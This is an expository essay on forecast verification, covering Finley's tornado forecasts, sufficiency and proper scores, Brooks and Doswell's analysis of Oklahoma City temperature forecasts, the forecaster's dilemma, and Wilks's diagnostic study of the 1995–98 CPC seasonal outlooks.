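Finley forecast too many tornadoes. In an example from Stephenson, he could have removed the excess by tossing a coin before each warning and issuing it only on heads. On average, this would leave about 14 hits and 37 false alarms, with 37 missed tornadoes, and raise the percentage correct from 96.6% to 97.4%. But the coin toss only adds noise to Finley's forecasts, so nobody who uses the originals sensibly could gain from the change. The percentage correct therefore ranks the two sets of forecasts in the wrong order.

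For skillful yes-or-no forecasts, sufficiency depends on two ratios. The first is the frequency of warnings when a tornado occurred divided by their frequency when none did, and it measures how much a warning should raise a user's estimate of the danger. The second is the same ratio for forecasts of no tornado, and it measures how much they should lower that estimate. X is sufficient for Y exactly when X's ratio for warnings is at least as high as Y's and its ratio for forecasts of no tornado is at least as low. Finley's ratios are 21 and 0.46, and those of the cautious forecaster with 20 warnings are 126 and 0.73. Neither is sufficient for the other, because the cautious forecaster's ratio for warnings is higher but Finley's ratio for forecasts of no tornado is lower. Users with r between 0.0085 and 0.175 spend less with Finley, those between 0.175 and 0.70 spend less with the cautious forecaster,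 and everyone else can ignore both.

Sufficiency has more conditions when the forecasts are probabilities. DeGroot and Fienberg give a test for two reliable forecasters, X and Y, who use the same list of probabilities. For each probability t on the list, the test averages over all days the amount by which a forecaster's forecast falls below t, counting zero when it does not. X is sufficient for Y only if X's average is at least as large as Y's at every t. Roughly, X must push more of its forecasts toward 0 and 1 while staying reliable. With 13 permitted probabilities, there are 11 inequalities to check, excluding the two ends. If X's average is larger at one t and Y's is larger at another, neither forecaster is sufficient for the other.

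If two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one is at least as good for every user. Ehm and colleagues note that real forecasts are rarely ideal and that rival forecasters often know different things. Sufficiency alone does not show that the weaker system can be dropped, because X can be sufficient for Y while Y still contains information that X lacks. Only the three-way distribution of both sets of forecasts and the outcomes can reveal that information.

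A better score is weak evidence of sufficiency. Ehrendorfer and Murphy showed in 1988 that a lower mean squared error is generally not enough to tell whether one system is sufficient for another, unless the accuracy of the better-scoring system is above a fairly high critical value. They concluded that comparisons should rest on the basic characteristics of performance, meaning the distributions themselves. Inferring a better score from sufficiency is safer. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), a system that is sufficient for another has an advantage in the resolution part of any proper score.

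### Whether a choice needs a single score

The best argument for single scores is that clear orderings are so scarce. A weather service choosing between two models must decide even though it will probably never have a proof of sufficiency. Brooks and Doswell themselves list choosing between forecasting procedures as one of the purposes of verification. Contests also need a winner, and Dimitriadis and colleagues accept that leader boards require a single number. DeGroot and Fienberg use proper scores to make such comparisons. Among reliable forecasters, a strictly proper score always agrees with sufficiency on the pairs that sufficiency can order, and it ranks the remaining pairs as well.

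Single scores can also have statistical advantages. The European weather centre ECMWF developed one to monitor rain forecasts and guide the development of its forecasting system. *A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP* reports that, for sufficiently skillful systems, this score is less sensitive to sampling uncertainty than established alternatives. A full table lacks this advantage when its cells contain very few cases.

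Choosing between forecasts requires a ranking, but a ranking requires weights, and a standard score sets them without regard to who the users are. The economist Andrew Patton concluded that whoever requests forecasts should name the exact loss function in advance. Ehm and colleagues agree for cases where somebody pays or rewards the forecasters. But they say that in many situations nobody can name it, for example because a national weather center serves a great many communities or because the users keep their costs confidential. In those situations they recommend the Murphy diagram, which at least shows a decision maker which users would lose from the choice.

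Measuring economic value instead of skill does not remove the difficulty. Jolliffe and Stephenson concede that skillful forecasts may be worthless to a particular user, but they object that measures of value depend heavily on the base rate and that forecasters can usually raise their scores by hedging. The dependence on the base rate is a good reason to keep the counts, which show the base rate. It is a weaker objection to calculating value for a known user, who faces a particular base rate.

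In 1893 the meteorologist Wladimir Köppen thought it about as impossible to put one faultless number on the worth of a prediction as on the worth of a person or a nation. He recommended that work inside a weather service use methods at least as strict as the full tables of forecasts and observations that the German marine observatory had been compiling since 1886. He wanted the public to get a direct statement with concrete examples and the opinion of specialists.

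## Temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City and the cost of counting

Finley's table has only four cells because his forecasts and the outcomes each had two possible values, but a day's high temperature has dozens. Brooks and Doswell studied this harder case using forecasts for Oklahoma City on 590 days in 1993 and 1994. They verified the forecasts first with summary errors and then with the joint distribution.

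Murphy, Brown and Chen (1989) had done a similar analysis for Minneapolis in *Diagnostic verification of temperature forecasts*. They found that the forecasts looked better or worse depending on the measure, and that the joint distribution showed where the forecasts were especially strong or weak.

Brooks and Doswell compared five kinds of forecast. The simplest, persistence, repeats the previous day's high. Two others came from Model Output Statistics, equations that convert the output of a numerical weather model into a forecast for one place. One set used the Limited-Area Fine Mesh model (LFM) and the other the Nested Grid Model (NGM). The fourth was the average of those two. The fifth came from human forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Norman, Oklahoma, who made it eight or nine hours after the starting time of the model runs.

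### The summary errors

| Forecast | Mean absolute error (°F) | Root-mean-square error (°F) | Days with error above 5°F | Days with error above 10°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 6.62 | 9.16 | 264 | 128 |
| LFM | 3.35 | 4.48 | 109 | 20 |
| NGM | 3.38 | 4.37 | 104 | 14 |
| Average of LFM and NGM | 3.04 | 4.04 | 82 | 12 |
| Human | 2.80 | 3.80 | 75 | 8 |

On these figures, the human forecasters were best, but not by much. Averaging the two model-based forecasts reduced the mean absolute error by about 0.3°F, and the human forecasts reduced it by another 0.24°F. Brooks and Doswell doubted that most users would notice a quarter of a degree.

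The LFM forecasts had a lower mean absolute error than the NGM forecasts but a higher root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight because it squares each error before averaging. For example, ten forecasts that are each off by 1°F have the same mean absolute error as nine perfect forecasts and one that is off by 10°F, but their root-mean-square errors are 1°F and 3.16°F. So the LFM must have made more large errors, but we can't tell from either measure when it made them.

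The Weather Service required its offices to report the mean absolute error and a count of errors in 5°F steps. The counts show that all eight human forecasts with errors above 10°F were too warm, as were 11 of the 14 from the NGM, although 64% of the NGM forecasts with errors of 5°F or less were too cold. But a list of errors doesn't distinguish a 10°F miss on a quiet day from a 10°F miss on the day a cold front arrives. To do that, an evaluator has to keep each forecast paired with its observation.

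### The joint table

Brooks and Doswell worked with the change from the previous day's high, so that persistence became a single forecast, no change. They sorted the changes into bins 5°F wide and put every change of 23°F or more into the outermost bins. This is their table for the human forecasters, with empty cells left blank:

| Forecast change (°F) | −25 | −20 | −15 | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | All |
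|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −25 | 8 | 3 | | | | | | | | | | 11 |
| −20 | 4 | 6 | | | | | | | | | | 10 |
| −15 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | | | | | | | | 14 |
| −10 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 5 | | | | | | | 39 |
| −5 | | 1 | 2 | 14 | 39 | 16 | 2 | | | | | 74 |
| 0 | | | 1 | 7 | 24 | 139 | 43 | 4 | | | | 218 |
| 5 | | | | 1 | 4 | 30 | 65 | 22 | 2 | | | 124 |
| 10 | | | | | 2 | 5 | 22 | 32 | 6 | 2 | | 69 |
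| 15 | | | | | | | | 7 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| 20 | | | | | | | | | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 25 | | | | | | | | | | | 1 | 1 |
| All | 14 | 16 | 22 | 43 | 74 | 190 | 132 | 65 | 22 | 8 | 4 | 590 |

The columns are the observed changes. Reading across a row gives p(o|f), and reading down a column gives p(f|o).

The bottom row shows that the temperature rose or fell by 18°F or more on 42 days. The human forecasters predicted such a change 30 times, the NGM 34 times, the average 24 times and the LFM only 21 times. Brooks and Doswell thought that, ideally, each size of change should be forecast as often as it occurs. They concluded that all the forecasts, especially the model-based ones, underforecast extreme changes.

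The human forecasters handled warming better than cooling. On the 139 days when the temperature fell by 3 to 17°F, their forecasts were too warm by 2.78°F on average. On the 219 days when it rose by that much, they were too cool by 1.15°F. Their mean absolute error was 8% worse than that of the averaged guidance on the cooling days and 12% better on the warming days. Over all 590 days the human forecasts were 0.49°F too warm on average, which makes their warming forecasts look better and their cooling forecasts look worse. After Brooks and Doswell subtracted this bias, the forecasts were 2.29°F too warm on the cooling days and 1.64°F too cool on the warming days.

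On the 30 days with a fall of 18°F or more, the humans did much better than the guidance, with a mean absolute error of 5.13°F, compared with 6.80°F for the average and 7.43°F for the LFM. Over all 42 days of large change, they underestimated the change by more than 12°F once, while each set of guidance did so five or six times. Brooks and Doswell therefore thought that the office added significant value on only about five days out of 590, though these may be the days that matter most to the public.

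The published errors support this more strongly than Brooks and Doswell argued. Multiplying each mean squared error by its number of days gives the total squared error, which was about 1,100 lower for the human forecasts than for the average. About four-fifths of that difference came from the 42 days of large change. On the other 548 days, both had root-mean-square errors of about 3.6°F.

### The curse of dimensionality

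The table has 121 cells, and Brooks and Doswell reached that number only by giving up a good deal of detail. High temperatures in the sample ran from 17 to 103°F, which is 87 possible values, so the joint distribution for one forecasting system has 87 × 87 − 1 = 7,568 free quantities. Changes from the previous day ran from −39 to +33°F. That is 73 values, and 73 × 73 − 1 = 5,328 quantities, about 30% fewer. Comparing two systems on the same days adds a third dimension:

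73 × 73 × 73 − 1 = 389,016

Each day supplies one set of forecasts and one observation, so collecting five sets for each of these quantities would take more than 5,300 years. Statisticians call this problem the curse of dimensionality. Every new variable multiplies the number of cells without adding days of data. Sorting by season, for instance, would quadruple the number of cells.

With 11 bins and one system at a time, the dimensionality falls to 11 × 11 − 1 = 120, which leaves an average of 590/120 = 4.9 pairs for each quantity. But the days are spread unevenly across the table. One cell, where the human forecasters predicted little change and little change occurred, holds 139 of the 590 days. Of the other cells, 76 are empty and 23 hold fewer than five days. Even with these bins, a three-way table for two systems would have 1,330 free quantities, as in the cloud-cover example, or more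 than two for every day in the sample.

The damage is worst in the estimates of what happens after a given forecast. If a forecaster issued a forecast on n days and an outcome followed on a share p of them, the standard error of that share is roughly √[p(1 − p)/n], provided the days are independent. For the human forecasters, the chance that the observed change fell in the forecast bin comes out as follows:

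| Forecast | Days | Share in the same bin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 218 | 64% | 3 points |
| 10°F cooler | 39 | 51% | 8 points |
| 20°F cooler | 10 | 60% | 15 points |
| 25°F warmer | 1 | 100% | no useful estimate |

The human forecasters predicted a fall of about 20°F on 10 days and were right on 6 of them, which gives a 95% interval of 26% to 88% for the true share of correct forecasts. The averaged guidance also forecast such a fall on 10 days and was right on 4, but these samples are too small to show which is better. With a single day and a correct forecast, the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%, and the formula for the standard error wrongly gives zero. Halving a standard error takes four times as many days. Learning as much about forecasts of a 20°F fall as the sample shows about forecasts of a 10°F fall would take more than six years of daily forecasts,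 if the service kept its models and staff unchanged for that long.

Wider bins would put more days in each cell. Three bins, for cooling of at least 3°F, warming of at least 3°F and anything between, need only 8 free quantities and leave 74 days for each. But a forecast of a 3°F rise would then count as correct on a day when the temperature rose by 30°F. Even the 5°F bins lose information, because they group a forecast of 3°F with an observation of 7°F but separate a forecast of 2°F from an observation of 3°F. On November 24, 1993 the temperature fell by 37°F. The averaged guidance had predicted a fall of 31°F and the human forecasters a fall of 39°F. Both forecasts were counted in the corner cell, although their errors were 6°F and 2°F. Binning also biases estimates of reliability and resolution.

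A scatter plot shows each forecast and its observation as one dot, so it needs no bins. Stanski and colleagues call it probably the simplest verification tool. But finding the average observation after a 20°F forecast still requires grouping nearby dots or drawing a curve through them.

### A line in place of a table

Brooks and Doswell drew the simplest curve, a straight line, following the method that Murphy, Brown and Chen had used for Minneapolis. The line approximates the calibration function:

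average o given f = a + b f

with

b = r s(o)/s(f) and a = (mean of o) − b × (mean of f)

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and observations, and s(o) and s(f) are their standard deviations. A reliable system has a = 0 and b = 1. If b is above 1, the changes that follow are larger than the forecasts on average, so the forecasts are too timid. If b is below 1, the forecasts are too bold. The standard deviation of the observed changes was 9.17°F, and the results for the four systems were:

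| Forecast | Standard deviation (°F) | Correlation with observations | a (°F) | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 7.56 | 0.87 | −0.17 | 1.06 |
| NGM | 8.41 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Average of LFM and NGM | 7.60 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.09 |
| Human | 8.17 | 0.91 | −0.51 | 1.02 |

The line gives an average observed rise of 19.9°F when the humans forecast a 20°F rise, and an average fall of 20.9°F when they forecast a 20°F fall. The averaged guidance was less reliable, with corresponding averages of 22.0°F and 21.6°F.

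The standard errors of the four slopes are about 0.02 if the days are independent. The human slope is about one standard error from 1, and the LFM and NGM slopes are about two away on opposite sides. Only the slope of the average, four standard errors above 1, clearly differs from 1. Averaging itself explains this. If two forecasts each have b = 1, the covariance of each with the observation equals its own variance, so the covariance of their average with the observation is the mean of the two variances. The variance of the average is smaller than that mean unless the two forecasts always move together, so the slope for the average exceeds 1. Averaging improved accuracy but made the forecasts vary too little, which a user could correct by applying the regression line.

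Each line uses all 590 days to estimate two numbers, so a day with a forecast of 5°F helps to estimate what happens after a forecast of 20°F. A full parametric model describes the whole joint distribution. If forecasts and observations are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve), the model needs only two means, two standard deviations and one correlation. These five numbers replace 120, and the empty cells receive small positive frequencies.

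The weakness of this simplification is that it assumes a normal distribution. With the observed mean and standard deviation, a normal distribution predicts 16 temperature falls and 17 rises of 18°F or more in 590 days. The actual numbers were 30 and 12, presumably because cold fronts arrive faster than warm air returns. A normal model would therefore understate the chance of the days on which the human forecasters helped most. Brooks and Doswell used the lines only to describe reliability, not to build such a model.

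### An ideal forecast also looks timid

Brooks and Doswell found that underforecasting looked much more serious when they grouped the days by the observed change than when they grouped them by the forecast. They considered the first grouping more revealing because it made the underforecasting of extreme changes more apparent.

For warming of about 10°F, the human forecasters look timid when the days are grouped by observed change and too bold when they are grouped by forecast. On the 65 days when the temperature rose by about 10°F, the forecast was in a lower bin 26 times and in a higher one 7 times. On the 69 days when they forecast a rise of about 10°F, the observed change was in a lower bin 29 times and in a higher one 8 times.

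Part of the second result comes from their warm bias, but even an unbiased forecaster would face a milder version of this contradiction. Call a forecast ideal if it equals the average outcome given everything the forecaster knows. The average observation after a forecast f is then f itself, so the slope b is 1. Measure forecasts and observations as departures from their averages, and suppose that they are jointly normal. From b = r s(o)/s(f) = 1 it follows that

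s(f) = r s(o)

so ideal forecasts vary less than the weather does. The average forecast for a given observation is also a straight line, with the roles of f and o exchanged:

average f given o = r [s(f)/s(o)] o = r² o

With a squared correlation of 0.81, about that of the averaged guidance, the average forecast departure is 0.81 × 30 = 24.3°F when the observed departure is 30°F. The forecasts fall short by 5.7°F on average, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

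The reason is that an observed 30°F can follow either a forecast of 24°F that was 6°F too low or a forecast of 36°F that was 6°F too high. Errors of either sign are equally likely after any given forecast, but with these standard deviations a forecast near 24°F is about 200 times as common as one near 36°F. On most days with extreme outcomes, therefore, the unpredictable part of the weather pushed in the same direction as the predictable part.

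Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call the resulting predicament the forecaster's dilemma. People tend to judge forecasters after a disaster, which, like the hit rate, favors those who always predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* shows that if a proper scoring rule is applied only to cases in which the outcome exceeds a threshold, the best strategy is to write every forecast as if the extreme event were certain to happen. A forecaster who believes in a probability distribution g gets the best expected score by announcing g with everything below the threshold deleted and the rest scaled up to add to one.

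The size of the effect depends on how predictable the outcome is. In the simulation where a deliberately biased forecaster beat a perfect one on the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecast had a squared correlation of only one third with the outcome, so on average it forecast a third of the value that occurred. Next-day temperature is far more predictable, and the shortfall is smaller. Economic outcomes are harder to predict. *Forecaster's Dilemma* compares four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. In the 10% or so of quarters with the highest inflation, all four appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

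Grouping by the forecast does not create this problem, because the outcomes that follow each value of an ideal forecast average to that value. For probability forecasts, a weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score also avoids the problem while emphasizing extremes. The unweighted score adds up the Brier scores for all the events "the outcome is at most z", one for each threshold z, and the weighted version adds up only those for thresholds in the region of interest. Every case still counts, so repeated false warnings of extremes worsen a forecaster's score. In the simulations, the weighted score again ranked the perfect forecaster first. It becomes unreliable when the threshold is so high that hardly any outcomes exceed it, because the forecaster who gives the region the least probability then gets the best score.

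Meteorologists are now having this argument about AI weather models. Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that three such models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the errors grew with the margin by which records were broken. They concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that models trained to minimize squared error learn to predict an average outcome, and that even an ideal forecast of the average would show this pattern on days chosen because a record fell. They compared four AI systems that issue ensembles (sets of possible outcomes) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Using weighted scores that count every case, they found the AI ensembles better for heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin, though the advantage for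 wind shrank as the margin grew. They also found that rankings of single-valued forecasts can reverse when the evaluator uses a different data set as the truth, so selecting record days may not explain all of the earlier result.

### Which findings hold up

The Oklahoma City forecasts were single temperatures, so the weighted score for probability forecasts is not available. The table instead compares each system with an ideal forecast that has the same correlation with the observations. It does so for an observed departure of 30°F from the average and for the number of forecasts of changes of 18°F or more.

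| Forecast | Average forecast when 30°F occurs | Ideal forecast, same correlation | Forecasts of large changes | Ideal forecast, same correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 21.5 | 22.7 | 21 | about 21 |
| NGM | 24.2 | 23.2 | 34 | about 22 |
| Average of LFM and NGM | 22.4 | 24.3 | 24 | about 25 |
| Human | 24.3 | 24.8 | 30 | about 27 |

The ideal counts are rough because they come from scaling the 42 observed changes by the ratio that normal distributions would give, and the real distribution has a heavier cold tail. Even so, they suggest that large changes should be less common among the forecasts than among the observations, unless the forecasts are perfect. The LFM looked worst when judged by whether the two frequencies matched, but it predicted large changes about as often as it should have, given the information it had. Its weakness was its lower correlation with the observations.

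Most of the underforecasting of extremes would likewise occur in an ideal forecast with the same correlation. When the change is 30°F above average, the human forecasts fall short by 5.7°F, and the ideal forecast would fall short by 5.2°F. The averaged guidance falls short by 7.6°F, compared with 5.7°F for an ideal forecast with its correlation. A quarter of its shortfall is therefore a real fault, because the changes it predicts are too small, as its slope of 1.09 already showed. A forecaster who tried to remove the whole shortfall by forecasting larger changes would make the forecasts worse.

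Selection also accounts for some of the rankings on days of extreme change. The NGM had the smallest mean absolute error on the 12 days of extreme warming, 3.83°F against 4.75°F for the humans, although it was worse overall and had a cold bias. Its forecasts varied the most and its slope was below 1. A system that predicts large changes too readily scores well when only days of large change are counted, and 12 days is a very small sample. Counting every day is fairer. When the forecasts are treated as yes-or-no warnings of a change of 18°F or more, the NGM had 29 hits and 5 false alarms, the humans had 28 and 2, the average had 23 and 1, and the LFM had 21 and none. The choice between the NGM and the humans depends on how much harm a false alarm does, as it did for Finley's users.

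The asymmetry between warming and cooling is partly real. An ideal forecast falls short about equally in both directions, so the dilemma cannot produce this difference. The overall warm bias of 0.49°F is about three standard errors from zero and does not depend on selecting any days. After Brooks and Doswell removed it, the two shortfalls differed by 0.65°F, which is less than two standard errors and could be chance. Part of the humans' apparent skill in predicting warming also came from the bias, since their 12% advantage over the averaged guidance on moderate warming days fell to 5% after the correction.

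The finding that humans did best on days of extreme cooling is the most reliable. Selecting cold days favors forecasters who lean cold, yet these forecasters leaned warm and still had the smallest errors. Their advantage also appears in the total over all 590 days, which involves no selection. Brooks and Doswell also list the 26 days on which the human forecast differed from the averaged guidance by more than 5°F, which is another safe test because those days could be identified before the outcome was known. The humans were closer on 15 of them and the guidance on 11, which is hardly decisive, but the humans' successes were larger.

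Two days in February 1994 account for almost half of the humans' total lead in squared error over the averaged guidance. On February 8 the guidance predicted a rise of 2°F, the humans predicted a fall of 9°F, and the temperature fell by 18°F. On February 25 the guidance predicted a fall of 15°F, the humans predicted a fall of 25°F, and the temperature fell by 30°F. On the other 24 days when they disagreed, the humans and the guidance were practically level. The joint distribution and the case list show much more clearly than the 0.24°F difference where the humans improved on the guidance, but two days are not enough to establish that the forecasters would do it again.

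Novak (2014), a later and much larger study covering several years of forecasts from the US Weather Prediction Center, suggests that the effect is real but depends on which guidance the forecasters are compared with. Human forecasters generally improved a great deal on statistical guidance for maximum temperature when they changed it by 8°F or more. They did not beat the best guidance available at about the same time, which came from bias-corrected ensembles.

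## United States seasonal outlooks of 1995 to 1998 and the pooling of data

Although the Oklahoma City sample covered 590 days, 76 of the 121 cells in the human forecasters' table were empty. Seasonal forecasts provide much smaller samples, since four years contain only 16 separate seasons. Evaluators usually get round this by pooling forecasts for many places, months and lead times into one sample. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, did this for the branch of the US National Weather Service that forecasts average conditions months ahead.

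The Climate Prediction Center divided the 48 contiguous states into 102 areas. In the middle of every month it issued 14 maps for temperature and 14 for precipitation. In each set, one map covered the next calendar month, and the other 13 covered overlapping three-month seasons that began between half a month and 12.5 months later. Wilks evaluated the outlooks issued from December 1994 to December 1998, which gave about 59,000 forecast-observation pairs each for temperature and precipitation.

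Each outlook gave the probabilities that the value would fall in the lowest, middle or highest third of the 1961 to 1990 values for that area and time of year. These categories are cool, near-normal and warm for temperature, and dry, near-normal and wet for precipitation. When forecasters saw no reason to expect anything unusual, which was very often, they gave each category a probability of one third. Otherwise they usually left the middle category at one third and moved some probability from one outer category to the other. For example, an outlook might give a probability of 1/2 for warm, 1/3 for near-normal and 1/6 for cool.

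### The ranked probability score

If a forecaster favors warm and the season turns out cool, the miss is worse than if it turns out near-normal. The ranked probability score allows for this by adding up the probabilities from the lowest category. Let F1 be the probability of cool and F2 the probability of cool or near-normal. Let O1 and O2 be 1 if those events happened and 0 if they did not. Then

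ranked probability score = average of (F1 − O1)² + (F2 − O2)²

and lower is better. The outlook above scores 0.28 if the season is warm or near-normal and 0.94 if it is cool. An outlook of one third for everything scores 0.56 after a warm or cool season and 0.22 after a near-normal one.

F2 is one minus the probability of warm, so the score is the Brier score for cool plus the Brier score for warm. Suppose a cautious but perfectly reliable forecaster moves a probability d from cool to warm. Each Brier score then improves by d², on average, over a forecast of one third. The forecast of one third scores 4/9, so the skill score is 2d²/(4/9) = 4.5d². A perfectly reliable forecast of a 50% chance of warm therefore has a skill score of 0.125, and one of 40% has only 0.02.

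Wilks found very low skill at every lead time. Skill was higher for temperature than for precipitation and fell as the lead time grew. The forecast averages, spreads and fitted calibration lines he published imply skill scores of about 0.04 for seasonal temperature at the shortest lead and 0.02 at the longest, and 0.01 or less for seasonal precipitation.

### What the reliability diagrams showed

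Wilks then drew reliability diagrams, with the probabilities sorted into 15 bins, and fitted a straight line to each calibration function. The lines for the seasonal outlooks at the shortest leads (half a month for temperature, up to 2.5 months for precipitation) give these frequencies:

| Outlook probability | Warm | Cool | Wet | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 15% | 9% | 33% | 18% |
| 33% | 46% | 26% | 46% | 24% |
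| 50% | 77% | 43% | 59% | 30% |

The forecasts had strong cool and dry biases. At the half-month lead, forecasters gave warm seasons an average probability of 35% and cool seasons 32%, but warm seasons occurred 49% of the time and cool seasons 25%. They gave wet and dry seasons about a third each on average, but wet seasons occurred 47% of the time and dry seasons 24%. The years 1995 to 1998 were warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 base period, and the forecasters largely failed to allow for this.

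The warm column also shows considerable resolution, since the frequency rises from 15% to 77%. Wilks found useful resolution for temperature at every lead, even a year ahead. He judged the precipitation outlooks successful overall only up to 2.5 months ahead. The slope for dry seasons was shallow at those leads and negative at longer ones, where dry seasons became slightly less frequent as their forecast probability rose.

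The slopes for warm seasons ran from 1.7 to 2.2, so the forecasters were underconfident and could have moved their probabilities about twice as far from one third as they did. For monthly precipitation the slopes were 0.62 (dry) and 0.44 (wet), which means the forecasters were overconfident.

### How a score near zero hid this

Wilks attributes the low scores to the biases, but that is only part of the explanation, because a constant forecast of one third has nearly the same bias. Write m for the average forecast probability of an event, q for how often the event occurred, b for the slope of the calibration line and s(f) for the standard deviation of the forecasts. Expanding the square gives

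Brier score = (m − q)² + (1 − 2b) s(f)² + q(1 − q)

A constant forecast of one third scores (1/3 − q)² + q(1 − q). Since m was close to one third, the bias terms nearly cancel when the forecasters' score is subtracted from this one, leaving mostly (2b − 1) s(f)². This term is tiny because s(f) was at most about 0.05. The skill scores were therefore low partly because the forecasters seldom gave probabilities far from one third.

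The bias matters for the skill that the forecasters could have had. The same formula gives approximate skill scores for temperature under three assumptions:

| Outlook | As issued | Actual 1995–98 frequencies, every time | As issued, with the bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next month | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Season, 0.5 months ahead | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Season, 1.5–3.5 months ahead | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
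| Season, 4.5–12.5 months ahead | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Forecasting each category's observed frequency over the four years, unchanged every month, would have scored better than the outlooks at every lead. Removing the bias from the outlooks would have at least doubled their skill. Correcting the slopes as well would have added less than 0.01 to the skill in each row.

Overconfidence can give useful forecasts a negative skill score. Mason (2012), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, gives an example with ten years of rainfall forecasts. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of above-median rain in five of the years, and it occurs in three of them. In the other five years the forecast is 20%, and above-median rain occurs in two. The Brier skill score is −0.12, which suggests that users would be better off without the forecasts, even though above-median rain was more frequent when the forecast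 was 80%. If the forecasts had been 60% and 40% instead, the score would have been 0.04. Mason therefore recommends testing seasonal forecasts first for discrimination alone, and measuring reliability separately.

The correlation between forecasts and observations does not reflect bias or slope, so, as Wilks notes, it would not have revealed the two main faults of these outlooks.

### What a correction was worth to a user

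Wilks corrected the outlooks with a formula that shifts them to the right average and stretches or shrinks their departures from it:

corrected f = q + k (f − m)

He chose the multiplier k to make the result as reliable as possible. For warm seasons k was between 1.8 and 2.6, and for dry seasons at short leads it was 0.5. The corrected probabilities for warm and cool no longer leave exactly one third for near-normal. For temperature, the remaining probability was a reliable forecast of near-normal seasons, although the forecasters had done poorly on the rare occasions when they tried to predict such seasons.

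If a business could insure against a warm season for 40% of the loss that season would otherwise cause, and it took the outlooks at face value, it would insure only when they gave warm a probability above 40%. But according to the fitted line for the shortest lead, warm seasons followed more than 40% of the time whenever the outlook was above about 30%. After the common outlook of one third, going uninsured cost an average of 0.46 times the loss from one warm season, compared with 0.40 for insurance. After an outlook of 38%, it cost 0.54. Most of the outlooks fell between about 30% and 40%, where correcting them with the fitted line would have led the business to insure.

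These gains are overstated because Wilks estimated the correction from the same seasons that he corrected. He compares the forecast user to a gambler who doesn't know that one of two dice has a second 6 in place of its 3. Knowing this would help the gambler only if the next game used the same dice.

### Whether anyone could have known in advance

For temperature, the evidence suggests that forecasters could have anticipated much of the warmth. The Center already had a tool that forecasts the average of the most recent years rather than the 1961–90 average. Peng, Kumar and van den Dool state in *An analysis of OCN and EOCN methods of climate forecast of CPC* that the ten-year averaging period came from data before 1994, so nobody had tuned it to the seasons that Wilks examined. The forecasters shifted their probabilities toward warm, to an average of 34 or 35%, but not nearly enough.

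The warmth continued after 1998. Baxter (2016), in *Evaluating CPC's Operational Seasonal Temperature Forecasts*, scored the shortest-lead outlooks from 1995 to 2016 with the Heidke score, which corrects the percentage correct for chance and here is 100 for perfect forecasts. The outlooks averaged 13.0, while forecasting "warm" for every place and season would have averaged 21.3. That means warm seasons occurred about 48% of the time, almost the same as in the first four years, even though the Center had moved its base period forward. A correction for warmth estimated from 1995–98 would therefore have stayed roughly right for two decades.

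The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters. The Heidke score ignores the size of the probabilities and gives zero to every outlook of equal chances, so the forecasters gave up points whenever they favored no category. Where they did favor one, their score averaged 24.4 and they were right about half the time. But they had picked those places and seasons as the most predictable, and Baxter cites an earlier result that a plain ten-year average beat the outlooks even there.

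Wilks reported that the Center had recognized the bias by 1999 and begun to correct it, but the correction was slow. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *An Analysis of CPC's Operational 0.5-Month Lead Seasonal Outlooks*, found over 15 years that the outlooks reproduced the warming trend but considerably underestimated it. The probabilities otherwise matched the observed frequencies fairly well, with slight overconfidence about precipitation. Baxter (2017), in *Improving CPC's Handling of Long-term Temperature Trends*, still found a cold bias in the reliability diagrams. The Heidke score was near 30 when the outlooks favored warm and only 5 when they favored cool.

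Livezey and Timofeyeva (2008), in *The First Decade of Long-Lead U.S. Seasonal Forecasts*, explain why Wilks found resolution a year ahead. In the first ten years of outlooks, skill hardly changed with lead time, except in the cold season during a strong El Niño or La Niña, the warm and cold phases of the tropical Pacific. They concluded that nearly all the skill came from those strong episodes and from trends due to climate change. A forecast that draws on a long-term trend is about as good twelve months ahead as one month ahead.

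Forecasters might also have made better use of the tools they had. O'Lenic, Unger and colleagues (2008), in *Developments in Operational Long-Range Climate Prediction at CPC*, combined the available prediction tools by formula and compared the results with the official outlooks for 1995 to 2005. On the outlooks that favored a category, the formula's Heidke score was 18% better for temperature and 195% better for precipitation. The formula's results were hindcasts, which Mason warns usually overstate operational skill.

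The case for correcting the dry bias in advance is much weaker. Baxter (2018) tested averages of recent years over 1981 to 2017 in *Recent Developments and Ongoing Challenges in Operational Seasonal Prediction at CPC*, and found them hard to beat for temperature but possibly ill-advised for precipitation, whose climate changes less. A user who raised every later probability of a wet season by 13 points after the wet years of 1995–98 would probably have been correcting for chance.

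### Thousands of pairs and a few dozen cases

The 59,000 pairs provide much less evidence than 59,000 independent pairs would. When one part of Ohio is warm, neighboring parts usually are too, and consecutive three-month seasons share two months. The 13 seasonal outlooks that the Center issued for the same place and season are also paired with the same observation.

The effect on a standard error is easy to calculate in a simplified case. If N observations all have the same correlation c with one another, their average is as uncertain as the average of

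N / [1 + (N − 1) c]

independent observations. For 102 areas and a correlation of 0.3, this is 3.3. However many areas one adds, the number never exceeds 1/c. Wilks noted that a forecast map typically had three or fewer major features, which suggests a number of about this size.

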